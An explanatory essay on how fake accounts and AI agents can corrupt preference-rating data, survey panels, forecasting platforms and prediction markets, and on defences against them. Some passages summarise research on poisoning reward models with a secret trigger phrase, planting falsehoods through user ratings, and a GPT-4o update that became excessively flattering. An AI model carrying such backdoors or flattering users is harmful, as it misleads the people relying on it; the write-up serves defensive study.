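Suppose that 70% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a tenth of all raters click at random, A's share falls to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. The reward model learns a slightly smaller gap between the answers, but A still wins. If that tenth always choose B instead, A's share falls to 63%. B would win only if more than 28.6% of all raters always chose it regardless of quality.

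An operator who cares about only one subject needs far fewer false labels. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 comparisons, 200 concern a particular company, and raters preferred an accurate answer in 140 of those and a flattering one in the other 60. Adding 81 false labels in favour of the flattering answers would give them a majority of 141 to 140. The false labels would make up 0.08% of the data, and a check of overall data quality would probably miss them. The number is only illustrative, because a real reward model also learns from comparisons on related subjects.

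Whether an operator can concentrate labels like this depends on who chooses the comparisons. If an annotation firm assigns them at random, an operator with 1% of the raters gets about 1% of the comparisons on any subject. To supply 81 of the 281 labels about the company, the operator would need 29% of the raters. Random assignment therefore works like the population sampling that X uses for notes, and it costs the firm almost nothing. An operator can defeat it only by controlling a large share of the raters or by learning the assignments in advance.

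Experiments suggest that training is more fragile than the simple calculation implies. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added wrong labels to the preference data used to train models. Raising the share of wrong labels by 10 percentage points could lower a model's win rate (how often a judge preferred its answers) by 30 points. One reason may be that a reward model usually sees each pair of answers only once or a few times, so honest votes on the same pair can't outweigh a mistake. A filter that discards labels in which a model has little confidence helped against some kinds of error. It would probably do less against consistent lies about a narrow subject, because a model trained on them would become confident in them.

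Deliberate corruption can also stay hidden until someone uses a particular phrase. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a dishonest rater who marked harmful answers as better whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase. Altering 0.5% of the data, or 500 labels in a set of 100,000 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the phrase was present. For the effect to survive the whole training process and reach the chatbot itself, the rater had to alter about 5% of the data, or 5,000 labels in the same set.

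#### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Chatbot companies also collect ratings from their users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Random assignment does not protect this feedback, because users choose their own prompts and can return to the same subject as often as they like.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed in experiments that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could plant a falsehood in a language model. The user got the model to produce the falsehood some of the time and rated it favourably, which made the model more likely to repeat it to other people after the next round of training. The same method planted invented financial news and made the model write less secure code. The researchers ran the training themselves, so the result doesn't show that a commercial chatbot would be equally vulnerable. Companies can mix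 in other data, limit how much any account contributes, or ignore ratings of text that the user had asked the model to repeat.

Thumbs-up data has caused problems for OpenAI even without an attacker. In April 2025, the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Those ratings came from ordinary users, so identity checks would not have helped.

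### How well the panels' defences work

#### Lasting identities

Following panel members over time can reveal inconsistencies that a single survey can't. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists what an AI agent would need to enter its panel: a phone number from a major American carrier, details that match public records, a steady location, and consistent answers about age and family across surveys. Verasight is describing its own product, but the logic is good, because each requirement raises the price of an account and losing the account wastes the money spent on it.

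But members can sell or lend their accounts. Litman's team found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker IDs for sale, and people trading advice on getting into surveys. The team invited members whose answers looked automated to video interviews and met real people, many of them outside the United States with limited English. In an earlier test, 96% of the suspicious respondents gave the Indian English names for pictured objects, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. A buyer whose AI agent can pass a survey also gets the good record of the purchased account.

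Records are most useful when a few members cause most of the trouble. Sehgal and colleagues found that 1.00% of submissions were AI-assisted. Without the 21 heaviest users of ChatGPT, the rate would have been 0.40%. The panel's present records would not have revealed these users, because researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for other work. Where a study's instructions prohibited AI, researchers still paid for all 60 assisted submissions that reached a payment decision. An account's approval rating is therefore almost no evidence that its owner works without AI.

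#### Device and behaviour checks

Checks on typing and mouse movement have worked better than checks on what respondents write. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors of machine-written text easily caught simple AI use but did little better than guessing against agents that kept up a consistent persona. Combining several traces of behaviour raised the detection score by 0.14, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

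Rilla and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since written answers separated their agents from people more clearly than timing did. But they compared the average agent with the average person, which can show that a sample contains many agents but not which respondents they are.

These checks become less effective as the designers of AI agents learn about them. Zhang and colleagues caught all the agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey but never caught the one whose designer had. They advise researchers to keep changing their tests, which Tchernichovski and Jacoby consider difficult because science relies on methods that others can read and repeat. An annotation firm doesn't have to publish its methods and can keep its checks secret, but then customers have to take its word for the results, as Westwood complained.

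#### Records and recruitment in person

Stricter identity checks can exclude genuine respondents. In a Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three ways of screening 11,114 respondents: trap questions, a commercial screening system, and matching names to the voter register. Screening generally improved the data, but no method was reliable, and matching to the register made the estimates less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

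Someone running AI accounts cannot sign them up for a survey that recruits people in person or chooses them from a list of addresses. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI respondents are virtually absent from the two big American academic surveys that interview people face to face. A person selected in advance could still use a chatbot at home, but only as one respondent. AI companies could do something similar by having a smaller group of raters work in a supervised office and checking the online workforce's choices against theirs.

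That costs more and changes who takes part. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a registry are the most likely to refuse biometric checks. A reward model trained only on ratings from people who accept such checks would learn their preferences.

#### Agreement between raters

Annotation firms can give the same comparison to several raters and flag those who often disagree with the others. This catches random clicking, but it can favour AI over people. If 70% of honest raters choose the more popular answer in each pair, two honest raters agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases. A chatbot that always picks the popular answer agrees with an honest rater in 70% of cases, so it looks like a better rater than a person.

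The method also works poorly against an operator who lies rarely. An account that votes honestly on 95% of comparisons and gives the opposite answer on the rest would agree with others 57.2% of the time instead of 58%. A firm would need about 15,000 overlapping comparisons to tell that difference from chance. Comparing raters within each subject would work better, because the false votes are concentrated by subject.

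Too much agreement among raters is also a warning sign. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that copies of one AI model vary less than people do, so a group's answers may converge even when each answer looks normal on its own. A firm could keep a set of comparisons on which supervised raters are known to disagree, and investigate if its online raters start agreeing on them.

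## Forecasting platforms without money: weighting people by their record

Once an outcome is known, a forecasting platform can grade every account that made a forecast and give more influence to those with better grades. Annotation firms can rarely grade raters this way, because no later event shows whether a rater's preference was right. Metaculus grades its accounts in detail but does not currently use the grades in its published forecast.

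### How Metaculus grades and combines forecasts

The most common measure of accuracy for yes/no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

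The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If they exaggerate to 90%, they can expect a worse score of 0.17.

Metaculus uses a different proper score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. This score penalizes overconfidence more severely. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. An account's Peer score on a question is 100 times the average difference between its log score and everyone else's, so the Peer scores on each question add up to zero. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so a forecaster who arrives on the last day, when the answer is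 obvious, gains few points.

Metaculus explains that its published forecast, the Community Prediction, is a median of the accounts' latest forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A median limits the effect of extreme answers, because an account at 99% moves it no more than one just above the middle. But weighting by recency gives new fake accounts more influence. The nth forecast, counting from the oldest, has a weight proportional to e^√n. Suppose 100 honest accounts have forecasts in place, and the older forecasts are similar to the newer ones. With equal weights, someone running fake accounts would need 101 of them to push the median beyond every honest forecast. With Metaculus's weights, 13 new accounts are enough. Three would move the median to about the 59th percentile of the honest forecasts, which would take 18 under equal weights. Honest forecasters regain their weight when they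 update, but the operator can update the fake accounts' forecasts too.

Proper scoring does not prevent this, because it encourages honesty only in people who want a good score. An operator who just wants to change the published number can let a fake account score badly.

### Rules on bots and second accounts

Metaculus's competition rules, last revised in June 2025, allow each person one entry and disqualify anyone who uses extra email addresses, identities or devices to enter again. Bots can't win prizes unless a particular competition allows it. People may use AI tools as long as the final forecast reflects their own decisions and understanding.

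On Metaculus, bots are declared AI participants. They have their own tournaments with prize money, and they can enter the Metaculus Cup, the most popular contest for people, but are not eligible for its prizes, according to a summer 2026 announcement from Metaculus. Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts by default. This gives an operator who wants influence a reason not to declare a bot, because the same software in an ordinary account would count toward those forecasts.

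The ban on second accounts also protects the prize money. Each winner's share is proportional to the square of their total Peer score, so a second account that copies a good one earns almost the same prize again. If ten equally good accounts split a pool, each receives 10%, but the owner of one could add a copy and receive 2/11, or 18%. Metaculus can ask winners for proof of identity and tax forms, which makes it hard for one person to collect twice. But an operator who wants to change a forecast never has to claim a prize, and opening an account is free.

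### What a ban on bots would lose

By late 2026, the best bots were forecasting about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best bots with ten Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus recruits for their strong records. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' answers. The Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03 points per question.

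The Pros still did better as individuals, since four of the ten beat every bot. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the ongoing Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but cautions that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it estimated how they would have done on newer questions. Alexander (2026) goes further in *The AI Forecasting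 Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions, though Wilson's figures support "equal" better than "beat".

Excluding accurate bots makes a platform's forecasts less accurate. If a crowd and a bot are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of their two forecasts has 20% less error variance than either forecast alone. At a correlation of 0.95, the reduction is only 2.5%, so a bot improves the average much more if it does its own research than if it repeats the crowd's forecast.

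Letting every bot in would also be a mistake. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points per question, far more than the best ten did. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that teams got worse as they grew beyond about ten bots, until the decline levelled off at around fifty. The platform needs a way to choose among bots, and the obvious one is past accuracy.

### Weighting accounts by their record

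Until November 2024, Metaculus published a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, that adjusted and weighted each person's answers according to their record. For questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* includes a similar comparison over a wider set of questions, with scores of 0.122 and 0.127 respectively.

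The gain in accuracy was small, but reputation weighting might also limit the influence of new accounts, a benefit the Brier scores don't measure. Thirteen new accounts could outweigh a hundred old ones under the present formula, but they might count for almost nothing under a formula based on records. This protection depends on how easily an operator can obtain accounts with good records.

#### Earning a record and then using it

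As on Community Notes, an operator can build up good records honestly and abuse them later. The easiest way to build them on a forecasting platform is to copy other people's forecasts. Metaculus acknowledges that someone could get decent scores by always repeating the Community Prediction, so it hides that prediction at the start of many tournament questions.

AI has also made real forecasting skill cheap. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 Metaculus analyses, puts the spending of the top 15 prizewinners in the autumn 2025 bot tournament at about $1.40 per question. At that rate, a record of 100 questions costs $140. An operator who enters slightly altered versions of each forecast through 20 accounts pays $7 per account. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because the accounts have to wait for the questions to resolve. Questions in the spring 2026 tournament, which opened in January,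 resolved between January and May. During the wait, the accounts improve the published forecast, so the platform has no reason to object to them until the operator starts using them to distort it.

#### Replacing a bad record

Someone whose account has a poor record can abandon it and open another, so a low score is a punishment only if it leaves them worse off than a newcomer. If new accounts start with average influence, any account with a below-average record is worth abandoning.

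#### Getting a good record by luck

With enough accounts, an operator can get a perfect record without knowing anything. Ten yes/no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of outcomes. The operator opens 1,024 accounts and has each one predict a different pattern. Exactly one account gets all ten questions right, another ten get nine right, and 45 get eight right. The operator now has 56 accounts that have been right at least 80% of the time, and can abandon the rest.

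If one person uses 1,024 accounts to submit every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, one account will get all ten right. Its answer to the eleventh question will still be no more reliable than a coin toss. A platform that looks only at that account may mistake it for a skilled forecaster, because a guesser would get all ten right only once in 1,024 attempts on average. To judge the record properly, the platform would have to know that the same person made the other 1,023 attempts.

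Longer records make this much harder. An operator needs 1,048,576 accounts to guarantee a perfect record over 20 questions, and with only 1,024 would have about a 0.1% chance of getting one. Easy questions make a perfect record more likely. If the favourite wins 90% of the time, an account that always backs the favourite has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row. Peer scores largely correct for this, because everyone else backs the favourite too.

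Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by their total Peer score rather than their average, so that no one can win with a few lucky answers. In spring 2026, two bots had top-five averages, but one answered only 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st, and the other answered 137 and finished 21st. Either bot could have been lucky or very good, and ranking by total score treats a specialist who answers few questions much like a lucky guesser. Some uncertainty remains even with long records. The winning bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 points over 288 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.2 to 22.6, which overlapped with the intervals of all the other bots in the top ten.

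### Making newcomers wait

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied the replacement problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each can gain by cheating the other. Players remember how others have behaved, but anyone can return under a new name, so cheats would keep coming back if players fully trusted newcomers. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a record.

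On a forecasting platform, this means new accounts would start with very little influence. The operator then gains little by abandoning a bad account, and the 1,024 accounts in the example would have little influence while they were guessing. This also limits honest newcomers, such as an expert who joins to answer one question in their field.

Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid this. A platform could charge an entry fee, which would keep out people who couldn't afford it. Or a trusted body could issue each person a single name that they can't replace, and use cryptography to hide who holds it. Personhood credentials are based on the second idea.

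### An account's influence as a budget

A platform that makes newcomers wait must still decide how much influence they should gain for each good forecast. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami worked out a rule for this in *The Influence Limiter* (2007). They designed it for sites that recommend products or films, but it also applies to forecasts.

Accounts act one after another, and each has an influence R that starts very low, for example at 0.001. When an account proposes a forecast, the software moves the published forecast part of the way towards it:

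new forecast = (1 − R) × old forecast + R × proposed forecast

An account whose influence exceeds 1 moves the forecast the whole way and no further. After the outcome is known, the software changes the account's influence by

R × (Brier score of old forecast − Brier score of proposed forecast)

Lower Brier scores are better, so an account gains influence if its proposal improved the forecast and loses influence if its proposal made the forecast worse. An account that copies the current forecast gains nothing.

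The rule limits damage because an account that makes the published forecast worse loses at least as much influence as the harm it does. This holds because the Brier score is convex, so moving part of the way towards a bad proposal adds at most that fraction of the proposal's extra error. An account can't lose more influence than it has, so one that starts at 0.001 can do at most 0.001 more harm than good over its lifetime, measured in total Brier score. A thousand such accounts can do a net harm of at most 1, equivalent to turning one perfectly right forecast into a perfectly wrong one.

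This makes the lucky account almost useless. Suppose the published forecast is 50% before each question, which gives it a Brier score of 0.25. An account that is certain and right scores 0, so its influence grows by a quarter each time. After ten correct answers, its influence has risen from 0.001 to only about 0.009, so it can move the next forecast less than 1% of the way to its own answer. A wrong answer cuts an account's influence by three-quarters. Across all 1,024 accounts, total influence falls from about 1 to 0.06 over the ten questions.

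#### The honest information it discards

Honest newcomers face the same slow start. Suppose a skilled newcomer's proposals would each improve the Brier score by 0.05. Their influence grows by 5% per question, so they need 142 questions to get from 0.001 to full influence. Their proposals would have improved the total score by 7.1 over that time, but the rule guarantees the platform only about 1.0 of that improvement. The platform may lose as much as 6.1 from one honest person to limit the total harm from a thousand fake accounts to 1.

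A bot can answer 142 questions in half a tournament, while someone who forecasts on ten questions a year would need 14 years. The platform could start everyone at 0.01, which would cut the wait to about 95 questions but let the thousand fake accounts do ten times as much harm. The bound on harm also grows with the number of accounts and offers little protection if an operator can open a million of them, so reputation weighting still needs some limit on new accounts.

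The limit also applies to total error, so it treats every question as equally important. An account can improve forecasts about film revenues and sports results until it has full influence, then use all of that influence to distort a forecast about a war. Its total contribution may still be positive, but that doesn't help someone who relied on the war forecast. A platform could cap the influence of any single account on its most important questions, but it would then give less weight to its best forecasters where accuracy matters most.

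### When honest accounts repeat one another

The influence limiter rewards an account only for what it adds to existing forecasts. Bara calls a report that adds nothing to those already received an "epistemic Sybil". The limiter would not reward such a report, even if it came from a person with a spotless record and no other account.

In Bara's experiment, AI agents estimated a fictional company's revenue from a short memo. The memo didn't state the total, so each agent had to calculate it from three figures, and agents sometimes made arithmetic mistakes. A formula that treated many reports on the same memo as independent greatly overstated certainty.

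Averaging the 32 readings reduced the error variance by only 18%, because every agent was a copy of the same model and tended to make the same arithmetic mistakes. If the mistakes had been independent, the variance would have fallen by about 65%. Even then, averaging would not have corrected an error in the memo.

#### How much 32 reports are worth

The variance formula for correlated errors can be rewritten as a discount. If m reports have errors with correlation r, each one should count for

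1 / [1 + r(m − 1)]

of an independent report. Bara shows that this discount, which comes from survey statistics, is exact when the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. With 32 reports and a correlation of 0.7, it is 1/(1 + 0.7 × 31) = 1/22.7, so all 32 together count as 32/22.7, or about 1.4 independent reports. The total can never exceed 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 4 reports | Value of 32 reports | Most that any number can be worth |
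|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The rows for 0.33 and 0.81 both describe Bara's experiment. The correlation is 0.33 if the calculation accounts for the shared memo but assumes that each agent makes its own mistakes, and 0.81 if it also includes the mistakes that the agents share. When the formula treated the reports as independent, its 95% ranges contained the true revenue as little as 26.3% of the time. That rose to at least 85.0% with a correlation of 0.33, and to between 94.0% and 95.3% with 0.81. To combine AI forecasts properly, a platform may therefore need to know which model wrote them as well as which evidence they used.

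#### Finding out who shares a source

The forecasts alone don't reveal the correlation. Suppose two reports agree, and each is right 70% of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that they are right is still 70%. If they are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. Bara proves that no rule that uses only the reports can give the correct answer in both cases. The best compromise, halfway between them, is off by about seven percentage points in either case.

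Comparing the wording of the explanations is no substitute, since the similarity filter that Bara tested barely responded to the true number of sources. Bara made the test deliberately hard by including similarly worded reports from different memos and differently worded reports from the same memo. At the chosen setting, the filter wrongly grouped 62% of the first kind of pair and wrongly separated 85% of the second, and no setting brought the higher of the two error rates below 85%. The experiment used one small model and invented memos, so the exact rates may not apply to forecasting platforms, where wording may be a better clue to what people have read.

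Forecasting platforms can also check whether two accounts tend to be wrong in the same direction, but this clue requires a long shared history. With 100 questions in common, the errors of two unrelated accounts can show a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. The check is weakest for new accounts, and an operator can replace an account with a new one whenever a pattern begins to show.

Platforms can also ask bot makers how their bots work, as Metaculus does in a survey that prizewinners must complete. In the autumn 2025 survey, 34 of 39 respondents said that they used a frontier model, and AskNews, a news search service, was a common component of winning bots. Platforms can use such answers to help identify bots that are likely to share errors. But if Metaculus gave more weight to bots with unusual sources, bot makers would have a reason to hide what their bots had in common, a problem that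 Bara leaves open.

A forecaster can also depend on the crowd it is supposed to inform. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a reason to stress this, but a forecast that close to the market price adds almost no new information, even if it is accurate.

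The same can happen among people, since Metaculus lets them consult AI. In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, each with one account and a verified identity, forty work independently and sixty ask the same model and largely accept its answer. If the errors of those sixty have a correlation of 0.7, their forecasts together are worth about 1.4 independent ones. But they would still be a majority in an equally weighted median, so if their answers were all higher than everyone else's, the published forecast would fall among them. Limiting each person to one account does not ensure independent evidence, because an identity check can't establish what each person consulted.

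## Prediction markets: what putting money at risk does and does not prevent

Thirteen new accounts can outweigh a hundred older forecasts on Metaculus. In a prediction market, splitting money among thirteen accounts gives an operator no more influence over the price than keeping it in one. Contracts typically pay $1 if an event happens, so an operator who wants a price of 70 cents for an event with a 50% chance has to overpay, and loses money on average. The operator can expect this loss only if the market pays out on what really happened, and on Polymarket the payout can depend on a vote by token holders.

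### Why a thousand accounts pay the same as one

Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade and raises the price as people buy. One common design is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It keeps a running total:

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the numbers of shares sold for each possible outcome, and b determines how much money it takes to move the price. A trader pays the value of C after the trade minus its value before. The price of an outcome is its term, e^(q/b), divided by the sum of the terms for all outcomes.

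Suppose a yes/no market has b = 100 and a price of 0.50. To raise the price to 0.70, an operator must buy 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 85, "Yes" shares. They cost 100 × ln(0.5/0.3) = $51.08. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth $42.36 on average, so the operator expects to lose about $8.70.

C depends only on how many shares the program has sold, not on who bought them. If one account raises the price to 0.60 for $22.31 and another then raises it to 0.70 for $28.77, they pay $51.08 in total. A thousand accounts making the same change would pay the same total, an average of about five cents each. If the operator had to buy the accounts, the attack would cost more.

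The play-money site Manifold uses a different formula, the constant product rule. Its program holds reserves of "Yes" and "No" shares and, in the simplest version, keeps the product of the two reserves constant. Splitting a purchase among several accounts doesn't make it cheaper there either.

Polymarket instead uses an order book, in which traders post offers to buy or sell at stated prices. If traders are offering 100 shares at 52 cents, 100 at 60 and 100 at 69, buying all 300 costs $181, however many accounts the buyer uses. But no formula guarantees that those offers will be there, so moving the price could take a few dollars in one market and millions in another.

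An order book also lets an operator trade between their own accounts. If the highest offer to buy is 40 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 60, two accounts with the same owner can trade at 58 cents and then at 42. If the site displays the latest trade as the market price, the operator has changed the published forecast at almost no cost. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study of Polymarket, describes two linked accounts that bought opposite sides of a bet from each other with "No" at 94.9 cents. They began selling 76 seconds later with "No" at 98.4 cents, and nobody else traded in between.

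### Where extra accounts still help

Sign-up grants can let an operator trade without risking anything of their own. If a play-money site gives each new account 10 units, six accounts together have enough to make the 51-unit purchase in the example.

Position limits also depend on knowing who owns each account. PredictIt, an American political prediction market, limited each trader to $3,500 per market in 2025, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026). An operator with ten accounts could bet $35,000, while an honest trader who noticed the distortion could bet only $3,500 against it. A limit without good identity checks may therefore restrain the people correcting the price more than the person distorting it.

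Fake accounts can also make a bet look popular by increasing the number of traders shown beside a market and posting comments that give reasons for the new price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, suggest that comments alone might move prices, although they didn't test this.

Leaderboards are vulnerable because an operator can use separate accounts to bet on both sides of a question. In one example from Sirolly and colleagues, two linked accounts took opposite sides of a baseball game, with 33,970 shares each. One gained about $15,000 and the other lost the same amount. Sirolly and colleagues treat this as a way to disguise false trading, but it could also produce an account with an impressive record. Anyone who copied that account's later bets would be relying on a record that showed no forecasting skill.

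### False volume on Polymarket

In a wash trade, the buyer and seller are the same person or are working together, so the trade adds to the market's reported volume without changing anyone's real position. Sirolly and colleagues searched for wash trades in every order-book trade on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. Public blockchain records showed them which wallets (accounts) were on each side of a trade, but not who owned them.

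They began by scoring each wallet from 0 to 1. The score was the share of its trading that took place in markets where it had closed a position, meaning that it had got rid of at least 99.5% of its largest holding. Honest traders often do this too, for example to take a profit. The software therefore adjusted the scores repeatedly, using the formula

new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of trading partners)

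where partners counted in proportion to how much they had traded with the wallet. Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other keep a score of 1. A busy honest trader may also start at 1, but if their partners average 0.4, their score falls to 0.7. The method works rather like a trust graph in reverse, since links to suspicious accounts make a wallet more suspicious.

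The study flagged a trade if both wallets scored above a threshold. For each market, it chose the threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separated a group of wallets trading among themselves from all other wallets. If no threshold separated them cleanly enough, it flagged no trades in that market.

The study flagged 24.2% of all shares traded. The weekly figure peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% in early October. Sports markets had the highest overall rate, at 45%, compared with 17% for elections.

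These percentages count shares, many of which were worth a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election recorded a volume of 326.5 million shares, worth only $2.6 million. The study flagged 98.5% of that volume.

The researchers also used direct transfers of money, similar names and similar trading patterns to look for groups of wallets with a common owner. These groups' losses give an idea of how little false volume costs.

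| Group of wallets | Wallets | Shares traded | Dollar volume | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trading mainly on sports | 1,028 | 792 million | $407 million | $511 loss |
| "Fantasy" | 514 | 109 million | $109 million | $1,347 gain |
| "TenChar" | 43,011 | 188 million | $1 million | $9,873 loss |
| "Lander" | 109,142 | 933 million | $80 million | $64,160 loss |

The sports network lost about $1.26 for every million dollars of volume. It could trade at so small a loss because Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities. A fee of 0.1% would have cost the network about $407,000, but honest traders would have paid it too. The most likely motive was financial, since many users expected Polymarket to issue a digital token and give more of it to people who had traded more.

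The 24.2% is an estimate, because nobody has a list of proven wash trades to test the method against. The study flagged nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets, all on the 2024 presidential election, because no threshold cleanly separated the suspicious wallets. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had estimated that about a third of trading in the presidential market was wash trading. Traders can also evade the method by never fully closing their positions. One cluster of 1,816 wallets did this, and the study flagged none of its internal trades. The decline in 2025 may therefore mean that wash traders stopped or that they changed tactics.

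Wash trading doesn't have to move the price, but it can make the price look more trustworthy than it is. One of the researchers told Fortune (2025) that it "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". Polymarket's home page also ranked markets by volume over the past day, so wash trades could bring a market more attention. Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying more on open interest, the total value of shares that people still hold. An operator can inflate that too by holding both sides of a bet, but has to leave a dollar in the market for each pair of shares.

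### How long a distorted price lasts

Early research found that traders quickly undo attempts to manipulate prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some participants in a laboratory market a bonus for pushing the price up. The others changed the prices at which they would trade, and the market remained as accurate as it was without the bonuses. Laboratory studies like this usually run only a few markets, in which students trade on simple information such as clues about the balls in an urn, so they are a limited guide to election markets.

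Real election markets gave similar results. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studied two attacks on TradeSports, an online market, during the 2004 US presidential campaign. On 15 October, a single trader's sales cut George W. Bush's price from 54 to 10 points in three minutes. The effect was no longer statistically detectable within five minutes of the attack's start. The effect of a 13-point fall in September lasted longer, disappearing about 45 minutes after the selling ended.

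Rhode and Strumpf also examined the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives openly bet on their own candidates. Newspapers carried many accusations of false bets, and the suspected attacks did move prices, but only for a few days before they returned to near their earlier levels. The two economists then tested manipulation themselves by placing random bets on the 2000 presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. Their bets made up about 2% of all trading, and prices usually recovered within hours.

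Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment, with a less comforting result. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. In one group they bought "Yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "No" shares until it fell by 5, and they left the third alone. They chose markets where moving the price would cost no more than 200 units of play money, then worth $2 in charitable donations. Because the assignment was random, any lasting difference between the groups was probably due to the bets.

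| Time after the bets | Gap between "Yes" and "No" groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered from 33% of the distortion in a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets on questions that Metaculus also covered recovered from 47%, compared with 23% for other questions, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). An outside forecast may help because traders can check the market price against it.

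Play money does not seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered partly, but those in the "Yes" group stayed higher on each of the six days with full data. Recovery may have been faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

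The results most likely differ from those of the earlier studies because these markets were less closely watched. The average Manifold market in the main experiment had 27 traders when the researchers placed their bet, while a presidential election market has many people ready to respond. The size of the price change probably matters too. When a price drops 44 points in three minutes without any news, traders can see that something is wrong. A 5-point move looks plausible, and some traders will assume the buyer knew something.

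In a prediction market, extra accounts may help their operator even though they don't make the price cheaper to move. Fifty small purchases over two days look more like fifty people reaching the same conclusion than one large purchase does. Rasooly and Rozzi placed only one bet in each market, and they think repeated bets of varying sizes could be more effective.

#### How much of the market's money an operator needs

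Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The whale always valued the contract about 10 points above its true chance. It needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

That figure depends on how far the whale is willing to exaggerate. Smart and colleagues also derive a formula for the error once the price has settled:

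price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

A whale with 40% of the money and an error of 10 points moves the price by 4 points. A whale with only 10% could do the same by valuing the contract 40 points too high. Dividing the whale's money among a thousand accounts would make no difference, because the formula doesn't include the number of accounts.

Forty per cent of the money in a market can be a small sum. If honest traders have $1,000 in the market, an operator needs $667 to reach that share. The model assumes that no new money arrives to correct the price, which is more realistic for an obscure market than for a presidential election. In the model, distortions last longer when other traders are slow to change their minds, and the price can swing back and forth when those traders follow it too closely.

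### When the operator's losses attract better traders

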